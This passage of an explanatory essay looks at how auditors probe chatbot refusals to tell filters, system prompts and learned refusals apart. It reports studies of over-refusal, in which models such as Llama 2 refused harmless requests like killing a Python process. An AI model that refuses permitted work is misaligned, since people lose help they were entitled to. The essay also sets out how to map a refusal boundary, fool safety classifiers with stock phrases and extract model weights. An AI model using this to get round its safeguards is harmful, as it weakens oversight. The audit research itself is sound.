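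The label "moderated" covers much more than refusals. In one example, Gemini's API gave detailed history about depictions of the prophet, while the web version added prominent content warnings. A warning may make a reply more cautious without withholding anything. Each route also gave only one reply to each statement, so the results don't show how often two replies from the same route would have differed. Sending every statement to the API twice would have provided that baseline.

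Even a large and reliable difference between the routes would not have shown which component caused it. Lipphardt and colleagues used the same instruction on both routes, but they sent it as a system prompt through the API and as part of the user's message on the web, where the company's own system prompt may also have applied. ChatGPT's router could also have chosen a different model. ChatGPT's web replies were on average 98% longer than its API replies, while Gemini's API replies were 34% longer than its web replies. These differences suggest that more than a filter changed, since a filter that only blocks text would not change the length of the answers it lets through.

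An API can have filters too. The researchers planned to use Gemini as another judge, but its API blocked all their attempts for stated safety reasons. They say they can't determine whether the differences come from policy choices, technical constraints or something else.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The comparison is much clearer for the names that ChatGPT would not produce in late 2024, because the app and the API behaved so differently. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the app ended the chat at "David Mayer" and the user had to open a new one. The API was unaffected.

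This comparison was also uncontrolled, since the app and the API may have used different system prompts or slightly different versions of the model. But neither difference would easily explain why the chat window closed, because a language model can't close it.

Other observations suggest that the text of the name triggered the block, rather than the person it referred to. Some users suspected that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild had asked for the block, which he denied. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT would talk about "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it began to write exactly "David Mayer". A user in *David Mayer bug!*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that the chatbot understood the name in an encoded form, and concluded that a filter in the application was responsible.

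OpenAI's statements support this. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake and kept it out of responses. In another statement, quoted by Mind Matters, OpenAI attributed the flag to internal privacy tools and said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. A "tool" that flags names is almost certainly an external filter, but it could be either a blocklist or a classifier.

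### DeepSeek's service and its published weights

The company still runs the API, and an outsider can't switch off its filters. Published weights allow a stricter comparison, because an auditor can run the model without any of the company's software. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

That month, in *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, Zeyi Yang of Wired compared R1 through three routes: DeepSeek's app, the servers of the hosting company Together AI, and a copy on one of Wired's computers. When Yang asked the app how the authorities treat Chinese journalists who cover sensitive topics, R1 wrote a long answer, but shortly before it was complete, a message suggesting math, coding and logic problems replaced it. This kind of block didn't occur outside DeepSeek's app, but some bias toward the Chinese government's positions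 remained in the model itself.

*R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) studies the refusals that remain. It collects politically sensitive prompts that R1 refuses and other models answer, and calls this behavior "local censorship" because it comes from the model rather than from DeepSeek's service.

If a refusal disappears on a local copy, something in DeepSeek's service caused it, most likely a filter or a system prompt. If the local copy still refuses with an empty system prompt and no filter, the model learned the refusal. The online service may also filter the same question, so a learned refusal doesn't rule out an external one. Using traffic measurements, Ablove and colleagues also found both kinds of refusal on DeepSeek's service.

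A company that hosted R1 itself could leave out DeepSeek's filters, but the model would still refuse some political questions. To remove those refusals, the search company Perplexity had to train the model further, and it released the result as R1 1776.

The main risk in this comparison is running the wrong model. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and is too large for an ordinary computer. Many people who run "DeepSeek-R1" at home are using a smaller Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. If that model answers a question the app refuses, its different weights could be the reason.

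### A pair with the same weights

The developer can remove this doubt by offering one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations working in these fields can apply for access to Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also gives Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

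Anthropic explained how the cybersecurity safeguards work when it released the earlier pair. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two together determine whether to block the conversation.

Because a blocked request can fall back to a weaker model, a tester with access to both versions should use the API with fallback turned off. Otherwise, a refusal that appears under Fable's name may come from the weaker model. Sending the same question to both repeatedly, with the same system prompt and settings, could give these results:

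| Fable | Mythos | What the tester could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked with a policy category | Answers | A safeguard that applies only to Fable blocked the question |
| Blocked with a policy category | Refuses in ordinary text | A filter blocked Fable, but the model would probably have refused anyway |
| Blocked with a policy category | Blocked with a policy category | Both versions have a safeguard that covers the question |
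| Refuses in ordinary text | Refuses in ordinary text | The model refused, because of its training or a shared system prompt |

Both versions could block a request because Mythos still has some filters. At the June launch, Anthropic said its safeguards were lifted only "in some areas". Anthropic also planned a biology program that would give approved researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A tester with all these versions could change one group of safeguards at a time, but couldn't tell from any of the comparisons whether the probe or the classifier was mainly responsible for a block.

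Comparing the pair can also measure over-blocking. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. By paddo's account, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Because the weights are identical, the gap is better evidence of how much the filters lower performance than a gap between unrelated models would be. The gap could still understate how often the filters intervened if a fallback model completed some of the flagged tasks.

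Testing single questions could miss many of these blocks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, but only after an average of 27 turns. The tester would need to compare whole sessions, and the two versions may have taken different steps by the time a session is flagged.

Testers also have to compare matching versions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing some searches for software vulnerabilities that it had blocked in Fable 5. A difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 could therefore come from the safeguards or from the new model.

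Most refusals fall outside the areas where the two versions differ. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. If both versions refused to discuss Mara Quill for privacy reasons, lifting the cybersecurity and biology safeguards would not change the refusal, and the tester would again have to rely on its form.

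## How learned refusals behave near the boundary

If every access route gives the same refusal, an auditor can still study how refusals begin as a request changes. In decision-boundary probing, the auditor starts with one input that the system answers and one that it refuses, moves between them in small steps, and estimates the refusal rate at each step. In simple cases, the resulting curve has a different shape for a blocklist, a classifier with a threshold, and a model that samples its words. But a learned refusal can depend so heavily on one word that its curve matches a blocklist's.

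### Probing with yes-or-no answers

The method comes from research on image classifiers, which assign labels such as "cat" or "bus" to pictures. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the final label alone is enough to follow the boundary between two labels. Their program starts from an image with the wrong label and moves it toward a correctly labeled original by making small random changes to the pixels. It keeps only the changes that leave the label wrong, so the image moves along the boundary. The program also uses the labels to set its step size. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of the random sideways steps stay on the same side. A much lower share means the steps are too large.

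Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by also using the steps that the earlier program threw away. Their method repeatedly halves the distance between two images until it reaches a point x on the boundary. It then sends B slightly altered copies of x and computes

direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.

Each u_b is a random direction and δ is a small step size. φ is +1 if the altered copy falls on one side of the boundary and −1 if it falls on the other. The average of the directions, each multiplied by its φ, therefore points roughly straight across the boundary, toward the +1 side. The proof that this works for small δ assumes that the score behind the label changes smoothly.

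Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. No word is 1% of the way from "city" to "street", and changing a few letters at random usually produces a misspelled request instead of a slightly different one. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, which could be changed in small steps, but an auditor with black-box access can send only text. The auditor therefore has to write the intermediate versions, and has no natural unit for measuring how far apart they are.

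A chatbot's random sampling causes a further problem. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) found that Chen and colleagues' method failed if a classifier gave a random wrong answer to only one query in 20. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the resulting images were nearly four times as far from the originals as without errors. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer removed most of this increase, but when one answer in ten was wrong, the images were still more than twice as far away as without errors.

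Their own method assumes that the probability follows an S-shaped curve between the two inputs:

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4s(x − z))).

Here x is the position between the inputs, z is the point where the probability is one half, s is the steepness of the curve, and ε is the rate of random errors far from the boundary. The program estimates z, s and ε, and sends each new query at the x where the answer should be most informative. A fixed threshold is the limiting case in which s is infinite and ε is zero.

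### Seven versions of one request

An auditor could test the chatbot that refuses questions about the invented novelist Mara Quill in the same way. Suppose the auditor writes seven questions that ask for increasingly private information, uses Quill's full name in each, and sends each question 20 times in new conversations. The table gives the number of refusals expected from three mechanisms: a blocklist containing her name, a classifier that blocks requests above a certain privacy score, and a learned refusal whose probability follows the S-shaped curve with z = 4, s = 0.35 and ε = 0.

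| Question | Blocklist | Classifier | Learned refusal | 95% interval for the learned refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What genre does Mara Quill write? | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0–16% |
| 2. When did Mara Quill's first novel come out? | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1–24% |
| 3. Which country does Mara Quill live in? | 20 | 0 | 4 | 8–42% |
| 4. Which city does Mara Quill live in? | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30–70% |
| 5. Which neighborhood does Mara Quill live in? | 20 | 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
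| 6. Which street does Mara Quill live on? | 20 | 20 | 19 | 76–99% |
| 7. What is Mara Quill's home address? | 20 | 20 | 20 | 84–100% |

On a graph, the blocklist gives a flat line, the classifier a single step and the learned refusal a gradual rise. The error bars show the refusal probabilities compatible with each count. They are wide, since 10 refusals in 20 tries fit any probability from 30% to 70%. Even so, question 4 distinguishes the learned refusal from the other two mechanisms very well, because a model that refuses half the time would produce 0 or 20 refusals in only about two of a million series of 20 tries. Questions 1 and 7 hardly distinguish the classifier from the learned refusal. After a few tries of each question, the auditor should therefore use the remaining queries on the questions with mixed results.

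The curve's apparent steepness depends partly on which questions the auditor wrote. Suppose the model refuses questions 1 to 4 with probability 1% and questions 5 to 7 with probability 99%. All 140 results would then match the classifier's column about 24% of the time (0.99^140). A question about which side of the city Quill lives on might reveal a gradual change between questions 4 and 5, but sometimes no intermediate wording exists.

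If a system had a sharp refusal threshold for every topic, but at different levels of harm, its refusal rate averaged over topics would still rise gradually. An auditor should therefore plot each series separately before concluding that a refusal is graded. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) is a useful precedent for a graded series. It uses 300 requests on ten topics, graded over five levels of harm, with two paraphrases of each, although each level contains different requests instead of versions of the same one.

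The second experiment keeps the meaning fixed and varies the name. The auditor asks question 5 about Mara Quill, "mara quill" without capitals, Tamara Quillen, Mara Quinn, Mira Quill, another living novelist, and "the author of" Quill's best-known book. A case-insensitive blocklist containing "mara quill" would refuse the first three every time and allow the other four. The classifier would refuse all seven every time if it scores only how private the information is. The learned refusal would produce about 16 refusals for each.

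Those counts would vary by chance. If a model refuses 80% of the time, about 96% of sets of 20 queries will contain between 13 and 19 refusals. With seven names, there is a 27% chance that at least one name's count falls outside that range. Before deciding that the chatbot treats one name differently, the auditor should repeat the test for that name with new queries.

Even together, the two experiments leave several pairs of explanations that are hard to tell apart:

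| Explanations | Shared result | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked name, or a learned refusal that depends on the name | Refusals follow the name, whatever the question | A stop code or another access route |
| A list with entries such as Quill + street, or a classifier with a threshold | A single step in the first experiment | Paraphrases that avoid the listed words |
| A classifier with a threshold, or a learned refusal with a very steep curve | A single step, with the same result on nearly every try | More versions and more tries near the step |
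| A learned refusal, or an output filter that reacts to some of the model's replies | A gradual rise with mixed results | Questions that force a suspected word into the reply |

Temperature zero makes the third pair even harder to separate, because it can turn a gradual change in the model's probabilities into a sudden change from answers to refusals.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

The simplest boundary probe is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one respect. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used such pairs to study over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe counterparts made with as few changes as possible. One pair contrasts killing a Python process (a running program) with killing a person.

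They tested each model at temperature zero and labeled the replies by hand. A partial refusal combines a refusal with some kind of answer.

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B without a safety prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |

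Without the safety prompt, Mistral also complied with most of the unsafe questions, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that it could distinguish safe questions from unsafe ones. The Llama 2 models fully or partly refused all the unsafe questions, but they also refused harmless ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model relies too much on particular words. This may happen because "killing", for example, appeared almost only in dangerous requests during safety training. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

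With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violence or crime in safe settings such as sports and games. It often mentioned the setting when refusing, which doesn't fit simple word matching. For example, it declined to explain how to harm someone "whether in a video game or in real life".

Both prompts in each pair contain the alarming word, so a refusal of both doesn't prove that the word was responsible. An auditor would also need a third version without the word, such as "How do I stop a Python process?" If the model answers that version and refuses the one with "kill", the word made the difference.

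Newer test sets vary the words and the request separately. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, but one asks the model to explain it and the other asks it to argue for a cause. It also puts alarming words into harmless settings, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry and "shoot" in competitive games. Training on such pairs sharply reduced refusals of the harmless prompts, which suggests that some over-refusal occurs because the training data contains too few such contrasts.

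Over-refusal may also depend on similarities that an outsider can't see. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that over-refusal is most likely for harmless prompts that produce internal states close to those produced by harmful ones. An auditor can judge similarity only from the text, and two questions that look alike to a person may produce very different internal states.

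Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, including XSTest, to six commercial models in August 2026. The classic over-refusal collections were close to saturated, so they are no longer very informative about current models.

Jordan also found that the kind of help requested mattered more than the topic. He took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same subject, and 263 were no longer refused. A blocklist of topic words would have kept refusing unless the rewriting removed those words. A learned refusal or a classifier that responds to meaning is a better explanation.

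### Learned refusals that look like blocklists

A learned refusal can still depend on a single word or name. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused to engage with questions that mentioned Hitler, but without it the model explained why Hitler invaded Poland. The refusals came from the model's response to a general instruction about safety. An auditor who tested the model with the prompt, traced the refusals to the name "Hitler" and saw more refusals after adding it to new questions would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that the name was on a blocklist.

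GPT-4 fully refused 13 of 25 harmless questions about the private details of fictional characters, and nearly all of its full refusals had the same wording. A model that reacts to one word, repeats one sentence and runs at temperature zero could look like a blocklist with a canned refusal. The pattern of GPT-4's answers gives some evidence against a simple list, because the model refused many of these questions but explained that Garfield, as a cartoon cat, has no immigration status.

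Separate classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that stock phrases could change the verdicts of nine safety classifiers without changing the substance of the text.

If a system refuses unrelated texts that contain a trigger word but answers every paraphrase that omits it, an auditor can report only that the system behaves like a blocklist over the range tested. The auditor can't tell from these results whether engineers wrote the rule or a model learned it.

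### Variation between tries, wordings and names

Near the boundary, a learned refusal should vary from one try to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, sending each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

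Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels. Some of this variation came from small rounding differences in the hardware, and some from the judge, which didn't always label similar replies the same way. An auditor who sees one refusal among 20 answers should therefore reread the replies before concluding that the chatbot's behavior changed.

The subject of the request mattered much more. 89% of requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Larsen suggests that models vary most where it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others, with a correlation of 0.18. This explains only about 3% of the variance in stability, but it makes the auditor's task harder, because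 the prompts most likely to make an auditor suspect a blocklist also tend to produce more consistent results.

Jordan's results suggest that most refusals by larger commercial models are also consistent. He sent refused prompts, except those in the harmful collection, four more times, for a total of 18,072 conversations. Only 399 combinations of model and prompt, about 9% of those tested, gave a clear mixture of refusals and other replies. The number per model ranged from 9 to 144. But four tries miss much of the variation, since a model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time will refuse it four times in a row 66% of the time.

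Different wordings can have a far larger effect than repeated tries. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares refusals of biology prompts under five framings, with 180 trials per model and framing:

| Model | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 31.1% |

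Depending on the framing, an auditor who used only one could have concluded that Nova Pro almost never refuses benign biology prompts or that it nearly always does. Opus 4.7's refusal rate hardly changed, staying at or above 83% under every framing. Either a filter for the whole subject of biology or a model that had learned to refuse broadly in the field would produce such consistently high rates, so refusal rates alone don't identify which component is responsible.

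The error bars in such a test can also be too narrow. Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 benign trials under the baseline framing, with a reported interval of 82% to 96%. But the 60 trials were 12 prompts sent five times each. If the model always gave the same result for the same prompt, the data would amount to 11 refusals in 12 prompts, and the interval would be 65% to 99%. Repeating a prompt improves the estimate for that prompt, but estimating the refusal rate for biology questions in general requires more prompts.

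Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta. The board sent identical political requests to ten commercial models, changing only the country or leader. The models refused an average of 34% of requests for criticism in five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% in five freer countries.

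Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and none of the five about Donald Trump. If the name made no difference, a split this clean would occur in only 2 of the 252 ways to distribute five refusals among ten requests. A blocklist of leaders could explain these results, but Gemini 3 Pro's are harder to explain that way. It refused three of five flyers about Xi and four of five about Thailand's king, whereas a fixed input list would give the same result each time. In nearly all its refusals involving the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini also cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in its reasoning.

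The test also shows why it is hard to change a real name without changing the meaning. Criticizing a king can be a crime in one country and ordinary politics in another, so changing the name also changes relevant facts. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing people in similar situations, or by asking about invented people, whom the model can't associate with real events.

### Whether training data alone explains refusals

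Translating a query also keeps its meaning roughly fixed, and can provide evidence about where a refusal comes from. A model might refuse political questions because its developer trained it to, or because censorship shaped the text it learned from. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing models and languages.

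Researchers asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. Each model received every question once in each of 100 conversations, in random order. The researchers used Simplified Chinese for all the models and also English for all except Baidu's Ernie Bot. A program counted short replies containing typical refusal phrases as refusals. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

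Refusal rates were higher in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the others. If Chinese training text were the main cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese. Pan and Xu also examined 30 less sensitive topics, where the Chinese models refused much less often. A general tendency to refuse, or weaker technology, would have affected those topics too.

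Pan and Xu consider government regulation a likely cause of the refusals. Since August 2023, China has required companies to prevent prohibited content and complete a security assessment before they release generative AI services to the public. Of the four Chinese models in the study, only ChatGLM predates the rules, and it had the lowest refusal rate. But this comparison depends on one model, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its behavior. They describe their study as observational and don't claim that it shows regulation caused the refusals.

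Pan and Xu's comparison between languages may also understate the influence of training data, because it assumes that what a model learns from Chinese text mostly affects its replies in Chinese. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 additional training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, including English, so the difference between languages can be small even when the influence of training data is larger.

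This experiment is strong evidence that training text can change a model's political answers, because the researchers controlled the text. They also found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, closely matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from such media, which suggests that their training data included this material.

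However, Waight and colleagues measured how favorable the answers were, not how often models refused, and they excluded refusals from the results of the phrase-completion test. A model can learn to praise a government without learning to decline questions about it, and missing information could lead to a wrong answer instead of a refusal. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, which could reflect either missing information or deliberate avoidance.

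The two studies together make it unlikely that exposure to state media alone produces these refusals. GPT-4o had learned some of the state-media phrases, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. Chinese developers may have used much more of this material, but the low refusal rates on less sensitive topics still suggest restrictions aimed at particular subjects. Developers could have added these restrictions through later training or filters. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs and didn't separate the two, so even convincing evidence that the refusals originated in regulation wouldn't show whether the model or a filter produced them.

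## What a copy of the refusal boundary reveals

An auditor can collect thousands of a chatbot's answers and refusals and train a model to imitate them, instead of testing one explanation at a time. This is called model extraction, and the imitation is called a surrogate. A good surrogate predicts which messages the chatbot will refuse, and the auditor can run it on their own computer as often as they like. It doesn't show which part of the chatbot refused or how the refusal came about, but it can help the auditor choose between specific explanations.

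### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

A copy can aim at three different targets, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define as follows:

- Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer, whether or not the original does.
- Fidelity is the share of inputs, from a stated source, on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included.
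- Functional equivalence means that the copy and the original agree on every possible input.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses to say what genre Mara Quill writes. An accurate copy would answer, while a faithful copy would also refuse. An auditor who wants to understand over-refusal needs the faithful copy because it reproduces the chatbot's mistakes.

A single fidelity figure can be misleading. If refusals are rare, a surrogate that never predicts one, such as an empty blocklist, agrees with the chatbot on nearly every message. The auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for refused and answered messages.

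Random sampling also limits fidelity. If the chatbot refuses a question 60% of the time, the best yes-or-no prediction is "refused", which is wrong 40% of the time. Asking the chatbot twice would give the same outcome only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Near the boundary, a surrogate should predict a probability instead.

### What a perfect copy leaves open

Even a perfect copy would not identify the component that refuses. It would give the exact refusal probability of every message, but an input filter in front of a model that never refuses could produce the same probabilities as a model without a filter. Both products would then have the same copy, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a stop code or a second access route.

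The copy also can't show whether a filter was handwritten or trained, because both kinds can block exactly the same messages. But it does limit the kinds of rule that could be making the decision, since the auditor can search it for results that no plain blocklist would produce.

In practice, a surrogate contains less evidence about which component caused the refusals than the auditor's own records do, because training it on the labels "refused" and "answered" discards the wording, timing and error codes of the replies.

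Systems with the same origin can also have different boundaries. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%, even though the copier had all of the original's training data and settings.

### Solving for a classifier's weights

Angluin's queries recover a blocklist exactly if there is one. For some systems that compute a score, an outsider can recover the actual weights instead. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

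score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))).

Rearranging gives an equation without the exponential:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β.

Each query therefore supplies one linear equation. With d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably varied queries are enough, or 11 for a model with ten inputs. Suppose a privacy classifier checks only whether a message contains "Quill" and "home", and returns its score:

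| Words in the message | Score | ln(score / (1 − score)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.119 | −2 | β is −2 |
| Quill | 0.500 | 0 | The weight of "Quill" is 2 |
| home | 0.269 | −1 | The weight of "home" is 1 |
| Both | 0.731 if the model is right | 1 | Tests the assumed form |

Three queries determine the weights, and the fourth tests whether the classifier is a logistic regression on these two inputs. If it returned 0.95 for a message with both words, it would not be one.

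*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) recovered logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average. When the models returned only a yes-or-no label, exact recovery took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many. A method that needed fewer queries trained a surrogate model, queried the original on inputs the surrogate classified with the least confidence, and retrained the surrogate on the results. After 827 queries on average, the surrogate gave the same label as the original on more than 99% of tested inputs.

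The yes-or-no method comes from *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). It starts at a point just to one side of the boundary and finds how far each input, changed alone, must move to flip the label. If one input has to rise by 0.5 and another by 2, the first has four times the weight. This recovers the weights up to a common scale, since doubling every weight and the threshold changes no decision.

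The method needs inputs that can vary continuously, but a word is either in a message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that for present-or-absent inputs it is NP-complete even to determine whether a given feature ever matters, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. Suppose a filter gives "home" 30 points, "address" 41, "phone" 57 and "please" half a point, and blocks messages above 98. "Please" matters only if the message contains "address" and "phone", which total exactly 98, but not "home". With 30 other words instead of three, there would be more than a billion combinations to consider, and an auditor could predict nearly every decision correctly without knowing that "please" matters.

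Extraction can occasionally reveal something about a system's origin. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits that compares each new image with stored training examples. They recovered recognizable versions of 20 stored digits by solving 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns. But they knew in advance that this type of classifier stores training examples and how many it had stored. They could not have learned from the scores alone that the recovered images came from the training data.

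### What researchers can recover from neural networks

A neural network has many more weights, and different weights can give the same output. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. One network might compute max(0, 2x − 1), while another computes max(0, x − 0.5) and doubles the result. Their outputs match for every x, so researchers can't tell them apart by querying them. Jagielski and colleagues note that reordering the units, or adding one that never affects the output, also leaves the output unchanged. Researchers can therefore recover a network only up to changes like these.

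ReLU units also make recovery possible, because the network's output is made up of straight pieces that bend where a unit switches on or off. For a small step ε, the quantity

f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x)

is zero on a straight piece and can differ from zero only near a bend. By measuring the bends in many directions, a program can work out the weights one layer at a time.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units each, using the raw scores and prior knowledge of the number and size of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for that prior knowledge. Its program tries a size for a layer, attempts to recover the weights, and looks for patterns that show whether the size was right.

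Copying a network is much harder with only labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a unit that is almost always on can block the standard method. In deeper networks, finding an input that switches the unit off can take exponentially many queries. They found a way to infer such units from the next layer. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), they copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units using only labels. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recovered the layer structure of image-recognition networks from either scores or labels.

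All these methods assume that the system belongs to a particular family of networks and that its inputs can take any numerical value. They can recover details within that family, but they don't test whether the system belongs to it.

Language models don't meet these assumptions. They take tokens as input, use other kinds of units and are far larger than any network that researchers had extracted, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer, a matrix W that turns an internal state of h numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Every list of scores is W times a state of length h, so all the lists lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Once the researchers had collected more than h lists, each new one was a weighted sum of earlier ones, which revealed h.

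For under $20, they extracted this matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada (h = 1,024) and babbage (h = 2,048). They also found h for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost under $2,000. The matrix was again recovered only up to a symmetry, since a change to W can cancel out a change to the internal state. OpenAI and Google then modified their APIs to make the method harder to use, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer support the queries the method relied on.

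The layers below may be impossible to recover, even with every score. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) could freely alter 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one inner matrix of a small artificial model without changing any output, because the model's inputs never exercised them. Adding two units that canceled each other out also left the outputs unchanged.

Copying a language model's behavior may be easier than copying the mechanism that produces it. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn a model's behavior from its token probabilities if a large table of those probabilities has a simple enough structure. Real models show this structure, though less strongly than the proof requires. The copy doesn't need to be a transformer, so its internal structure isn't evidence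 about the original's.

### Comparing a short rule with a flexible model

An auditor can learn more by making several copies and comparing them. One could be a short rule, such as "refuse any message that contains Mara Quill", and another a flexible model with many weights. The auditor fits both to the same answers and tests them on new messages, because a flexible model can memorize the ones it was fitted to.

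If the flexible model is right on 995 of 1,000 new messages and the rule on 970, the rule is missing something, perhaps only a second entry such as "M. Quill". The auditor should therefore read the rule's 30 errors before rejecting blocklists in general. If both do equally well, the auditor can run them on a million messages without querying the chatbot, then send it only the messages on which they disagree.

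Tramèr and colleagues used this approach, which they call "extract-and-test", on commercial prediction services whose documentation left out some details. They fitted one candidate design after another and kept those that predicted further answers. They concluded that Amazon computed the probabilities of all categories with one joint formula, while BigML trained a separate yes-or-no model for each category. They could detect this small difference because the services returned precise scores, and yes-or-no answers would probably have revealed much less.

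Even if a short rule fits a model's refusals perfectly, nobody may have written that rule. In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a program that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree to imitate it. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav ran Angluin's algorithm for learning automata on trained networks. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each symbol. A network that has learned a pattern that an automaton can describe may have an exact short description, even though its developers only gave it examples. Weiss and her colleagues also used the networks' internal states to look for counterexamples, which an auditor with black-box access can't do.

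### Predicting ChatGPT's refusals

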